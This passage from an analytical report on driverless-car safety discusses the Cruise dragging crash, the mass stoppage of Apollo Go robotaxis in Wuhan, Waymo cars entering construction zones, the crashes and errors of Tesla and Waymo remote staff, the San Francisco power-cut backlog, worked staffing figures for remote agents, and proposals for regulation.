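Exponent found three errors that led the car to move, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. The car chose its response partly by the type of collision. Because of the second error, it classified this one as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to move out of traffic. Cruise issued a recall in November 2023 to address this logic, telling NHTSA that its collision detection could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

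Pulling over was meant as a safety feature, but it was the wrong response for the Cruise car because the software had misidentified what had just happened. It would have been sensible if another car had scraped the Cruise car's door, and the Waymo on US 101 should have done it if there had been anywhere to go. In the Pony.ai crash, the car shut down over a location error that didn't exist, while in the Cruise crash a real location error helped to set the car moving.

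The self-check that finally stopped the car also got the cause wrong. It detected a slipping wheel but not the person under the car. Without the check, though, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A check that reacted only to faults whose cause it could identify would probably have been slower to stop the car.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least a remote worker's permission, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. In Scottsdale, however, a car that waited for permission would have stayed on the boy's foot until somebody gave it. "Always stop" and "always pull over" both fail as rules because the right action depends on what is under and around the car, and a collision may leave the car's sensors unable to detect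 that. The woman was too close to the Cruise car for its lidar (laser sensors) to cover her properly, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. A sensible default might be for the car to stay still until a person has looked through every camera, and then to move only if that would help, though the value of this default depends on how quickly the person looks.

The commissioned reports are the best public account of the crash, but they have limits. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Both reports also excluded safety engineering practice from their scope, so the lessons about design come from Koopman, not the investigators. The dragging became a scandal because regulators learned of it late. In its statement on the findings, Cruise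 quotes California's DMV as saying it suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### A hundred cars at once in Wuhan

Driverless cars can also stop in large numbers at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that calls to the police began at 8:57 pm and that there were some minor collisions. The police said nobody was hurt. The cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over, and some were in the fast lane of an expressway (Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026)).

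Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's ring road. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that after about half an hour an automated message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors worked, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the side of the road, according to the Hong Kong news report *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (HK01). He was still afraid to get out because he didn't know where he could walk.

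The stops must have had a common cause, such as a server, network or software update that all the cars relied on. If 1,000 cars each stopped independently, on average once every 1,000 hours, the city would have about one stop an hour, and 100 in an evening would be practically impossible.

The police called it a "system failure", which could mean many things. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and the company's computers was more likely to have failed than the driving software. Industry sources quoted in Chinese media suspected that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. Both explanations could be true, since a car may be programmed to stop when it loses contact. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, stated that this had happened but named no source.

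Lu's experience fits that explanation, because a car that can later drive itself to the roadside had working steering, brakes and sensors when it stopped. But a faulty update or an overloaded server could have had the same effect. On its August earnings call, Baidu (2026) attributed lower ride numbers to "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities" and mentioned a "systematic review" of its driving systems and procedures. Service in Wuhan had begun to return by then, mainly in the suburbs. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

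To find the cause, an investigator would compare when each car stopped with when it lost contact. If every car stopped a fixed interval after losing contact, a timeout rule is the likely cause. If cars stopped while still connected, that would suggest the cause was something the company's computers had sent them or failed to send.

If lost contact was the cause, each car followed a rule that seems prudent for a single vehicle, since a car that nobody can help perhaps shouldn't keep driving for long. But network failures are most likely to affect many cars at once. One crew could quickly clear a single stopped car, but ten crews that each needed half an hour per car would take five hours to clear 100. A hundred supervised cars with the same fault would have caused little trouble, because their supervisors would have driven them away.

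Shared failures also make the harm of driverless operation hard to estimate from past mileage. In the break-even test for removing the supervisor, D is the harm that driverless operation adds. A fleet may cause very little of this harm for years and then a great deal in one evening, so a good record over millions of miles is only weak evidence that D is small.

China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026). In August it released a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect in July 2027 and covers when and how a car should start a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. 凤凰网科技 reported that a draft completed in June required cars to use their onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or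 a failure of remote assistance. Under such a rule, a car that lost its connection on the ring road would have to drive itself somewhere safer.

### Waymos that should have stopped

Waymo suspended its freeway rides in November 2026 after its cars made the opposite error, failing to recognise hazards and driving on. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on 5 November and that another tried to pass the highway patrol the next day. Officers had to block that car's path with their cruisers before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

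Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area passed through gaps in a line of cones and entered freeway lanes that were closed. A passenger in one car that month told CBS News that it sped up when it reached the construction signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled its fleet of nearly 3,900 cars in June, updated the software and returned to freeways in July. Less than four months later, its cars drove into roadworks again.

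As far as anyone has reported, nothing in these cars was broken, so no self-check would have stopped them. Exponent likewise found no hardware or software failure in Cruise's car. Self-checks can detect a failed sensor or a computer that has stopped responding, but not software that works as designed and misreads the road. In a supervised car, the person at the wheel might have noticed the cones. A driverless car that does not recognise a closure will not respond to it with a minimal risk manoeuvre.

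According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars may have driven into the closures because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If a stop in a live lane was one of those hazards, Waymo's efforts to avoid crashes like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge may have made its cars too likely to keep going. The quoted wording doesn't establish this, but any attempt to reduce needless stops carries that risk.

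California's restriction has no end date. Waymo must show the DMV that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the restriction is lifted. Until then, its passengers travel on city streets, where traffic is slower and a needless stop usually does less harm. However, the car that stopped on US 101 in October 2025 was on the freeway even though it was not supposed to be.

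## Errors by remote staff who assist or drive the cars

When a driverless car can't handle a situation, it often stops and requests help from a person in an office. At most companies that person only gives advice, but Tesla's staff may also steer the car remotely. In both cases a human is making driving decisions again, and some of the errors that in-car supervisors make recur in a different form.

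### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Their answers show that a session of remote assistance goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something its software can't interpret with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
2. An agent opens a session and looks at the scene through the car's cameras.
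3. The agent answers a question, suggests a course of action, or approves one that the software has proposed.
4. The software compares the advice with what the sensors currently detect, and then follows, adjusts, delays or rejects it.
5. If nobody answers, the car has to make itself safe alone.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes such a system for Aurora's driverless lorries. If no agent responded, for example, a lorry would pull off the freeway. In a letter that Markey's office published in the same file as Interiano's, May Mobility says that its agents have no access to the steering or brakes.

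Agents can also help after a crash. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Waymo's agents do not passively watch live video, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, a summary of the company's reply to Markey. This spares them the constant monitoring that in-car supervisors do badly. But because agents join partway through a situation, they may not know what happened in the seconds before, much like a driver who looks up from an email at a takeover request.

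The same summary reports that Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before a human responds, so most requests are needless, at least in hindsight. However, a car that requests help early may get it sooner when it does need it. Needless requests do little harm while agents have time to spare, but they do harm when many cars send them at once.

### How remote driving works

Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They do so as a last resort, after other fixes have failed, from offices in Austin and Palo Alto (Particle.news' *Senate Probe Reveals Robotaxi Reliance on Remote Staff*). The two kinds of help differ as follows:

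| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | The software is unsure | The car is stuck |
| What the person can do | Answer, suggest or approve | Steer, accelerate and brake |
| Who avoids obstacles | The software | The remote driver |
| Effect of a slow connection | The advice may be out of date | The driver steers by an old picture |

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. It is less clear what protection remains when a person drives the car remotely. Tesla's crash reports don't establish whether the car can still override a remote driver's command and brake for an obstacle.

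Connection delay, or latency, matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time, and the remote driver's reaction time adds to that distance. Tesla did not give Markey a figure for its latency. Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Delays of that size rarely matter for Waymo because its agents only advise the cars.

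Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained team in the United States can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a traffic lane. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that Waymo told Markey the team had never used the tool outside training.

### Tesla's five remote-driving crashes

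Tesla used to redact the descriptions in the crash reports it files with NHTSA. It stopped in May 2026, and the descriptions revealed that remote staff had been driving in two of the crashes. Tesla has since reported three more:

| Date | Place | Situation before the crash | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Stopped at the side of a street | Metal fence | 8 mph |
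| January 2026 | Austin | Stopped on a street | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Stopped on a dead-end road | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | In an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) gives the details of the August crashes. On 24 November the total was still five, out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the latest NHTSA data.

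A safety monitor was on board in the first two crashes and had asked for remote help. In July 2025 the car would not move forward, so a remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left across the street and mounted the kerb. In January the monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver drove straight into the barricade, scraping the front-left wing and tyre. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* confirms that neither car had passengers.

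The software, the monitor or the remote driver could have been in control of those cars. The monitor may have assumed that the remote driver had seen the fence, while the remote driver may have counted on the monitor to stop the car. It isn't clear from the reports whether this happened or whether the monitor tried to intervene. But the arrangement creates a risk of a new kind of mode confusion, in which two people have different beliefs about who is responsible for braking.

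Tesla's records are also unclear about who was driving. According to Motorhead, Tesla listed its automation as "verified engaged" in all five reports, although a person was driving. Two of the reports mentioned the remote driver only in the description, not in the field meant for that. Anyone who counted crashes from the coded fields alone would attribute those two to the software. The form for Waymo's motorcycle crash in Mountain View had the opposite flaw, since it recorded only manual driving.

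A poor view seems to explain at least the slowest crashes better than latency does. At 0.4 mph, a car moves only about 5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. The remote driver in Dallas probably misjudged the gap beside the SUV, because gaps are hard to judge from camera images and without any feel for the car. In Houston, the stump was hidden in a grassy slope, so someone in the car might have hit it too.

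Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert points out, but this would be true however well the remote drivers performed, because a takeover without a collision produces no crash report. Five crashes would be a terrible record in 50 remote takeovers and a good one in 50,000, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely.

Remote drivers also take over cars that the software couldn't free, often in narrow spaces where the software makes mistakes too. In January 2026 a Tesla came to a blocked alley, reversed under software control and hit a wooden electricity pole at 1 mph, according to reports reproduced by Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. A fair test would compare how often remote drivers hit something per rescue with how often people who walk to the stuck car and drive it out do.

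For comparison, Motorhead found no remote driver in any of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. The companies' remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them, so this result is expected and is little evidence of whether their advice is good.

### Supervisors in the car behind

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis were driving in Austin without safety monitors in the car. A passenger's video shows other cars following them, and *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the monitors had moved into these chase cars.

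A monitor in a chase car can't touch the robotaxi's wheel or pedals, but has a worse view, mostly of the back of the robotaxi, and someone must also drive the chase car. If the monitor could not stop the robotaxi, the chase car could help only after something had gone wrong.

By August, Tesla's Austin fleet seemed to be operating without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). But a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, still had a monitor when it drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park that month (AutoGuide, *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*). The three remote-driving crashes since May show that removing monitors from the cars has not ended human control.

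### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin came upon a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a Waymo that sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody crashed.

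The car had already done the right thing, and a remote agent's wrong answer undid it. This resembles a needless takeover by a supervisor in the car, except that the agent never touched the controls. It also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice. Software can reject a suggestion to drive into a pedestrian it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its own assessment was uncertain.

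Neither the lack of an American driving licence nor an outdated picture seems likely to explain the agent's error, though Markey's report raises both possibilities. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. The typical delay there is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was stationary for much longer than that. The agent may have had a poor view of the stop arms, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It could learn a lot by showing the same pictures and question to other agents, since a high error rate among them would suggest that the display was at fault.

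Waymo could also change how much weight the car gives to an agent's answer. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After one "No", that chance is still 1%. If passing an active bus does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance exceeds about 0.1%, so one "No" is not enough. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 0.01%, and the car could go. This assumes that the two agents' mistakes are independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

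These figures are illustrative, and Waymo hasn't published how its software combines an agent's answer with its own evidence. A stricter rule would also make cars wait for parked buses and delay the traffic behind them. But the software could apply the rule only to questions where a wrong answer might endanger a child.

The incident happened about a month after Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars, following reports that they were passing stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating other cases in Austin, including one on 14 January and one on 25 March (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). The wrong answer from remote staff in this incident does not establish that they contributed to the others.

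### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can handle a dark signal alone by treating it as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. This created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

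Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It did not publish how many requests came in, how many agents were working or how long cars waited. Its account therefore confirms that requests arrived faster than staff could handle them, at least for a time, but it is unclear how far behind they fell.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account largely supports him, but the software contributed by sending so many requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. The checks were manageable when a few hundred cars used them, but they became a bottleneck when many cars needed them on the same afternoon.

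Smith, who has experienced this himself, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who deals with one car at a time may give each a sensible answer and still not clear the jam.

Waymo's main remedy is to send cars information about power cuts so that they can pass dark traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce needless requests to remote staff, but it will also remove a human check at some junctions where it might have caught a mistake. That seems reasonable if the cars handle dark traffic lights well, which Waymo could show by publishing how often agents' answers changed what the car did.

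### How many staff a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents follows from a simple formula:

busy agents = cars in service × requests per car per hour × handling time in hours

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis in early 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all 3,000 cars were in service, the agents could have given each car at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour on average. That is far too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, which sceptics sometimes suggest they do. We can't tell from this figure how often the cars needed help, because 1.4 minutes could be one long session or a dozen short ones. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

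Suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and an agent takes one minute to handle it. On average, 50 agents are busy (3,000 × 1/60). A company needs more than 50, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue would soon form with only 50. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents typically varies by about the square root of the average, or about 7 in either direction. With 70 agents, only about one request in 200 would have to wait.

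Larger fleets need fewer spare staff per car to cover this kind of variation. With 30,000 cars, the average number of busy agents would rise tenfold, to 500, but the typical variation would roughly triple, to about 22. A company can therefore employ fewer agents per car as it grows, even if its software doesn't improve.

A power cut breaks the assumption that requests are independent. Suppose it affects 300 of the 3,000 cars, and each of these meets a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and then needs a minute of an agent's time. If agents answered at once, each affected car would send 20 requests an hour:

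| Cars | Number | Requests per car per hour | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the power cut | 300 | 20 | 100 |
| Elsewhere | 2,700 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 145 |

The company has only 70 agents, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough cars are in it. If agents take requests in order, the wait settles at about seven minutes. Each affected car then drives for two minutes and stands still for eight, often at a junction. Cars in other cities also wait seven minutes, although the traffic lights there are working.

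Hiring twice as many agents would solve this, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Having the cars request confirmation at only one dark signal in ten would be cheaper and would reduce the number of busy agents to about 60. The company could also prioritize requests from cars blocking live lanes, or let an agent apply one answer to every car approaching the same junction. Sharing answers this way would save the most time, but a wrong answer would go to all of those cars.

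A design is safest when a long wait for a remote agent's answer does little harm. Aurora says its lorries meet this standard, since a missing answer should not affect their safety. A car that has already stopped in a junction can't meet it so easily, and in the Wuhan stoppage the cars may have stopped because they lost contact with the company's computers. More staff wouldn't help in that case, because agents couldn't reach the cars.

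### Rules for remote staff

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its report in March 2026. Companies set their own latency limits, shift lengths and staff qualifications. Aurora's agents, for example, work 12-hour shifts and must have at least five years' driving history. May Mobility's agents fill in a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are rested and sober. The guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which Aurora says it follows, is voluntary.

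Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. Missy Cummings, the expert witness in the Key Largo trial, also argued after the power cut that remote assistance needs regulation (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Federal crash reporting covers robotaxis, which is how Tesla's remote-driving crashes became public. But it would not by itself reveal a wrong answer from remote staff that led to no crash, as happened in Austin.

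China for a long time required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress, which has since reported that the rule was loosened. At that ratio, the 3,000 cars in the example would have 1,000 agents, far more than the 145 they needed in the power cut. But 950 of those agents would be idle on a normal day, and a company would need the same number even if its software rarely needed help. A limit on how long cars may wait for an answer would address the problem more directly, provided that regulators tested it in a simulated power cut as well as under normal conditions.
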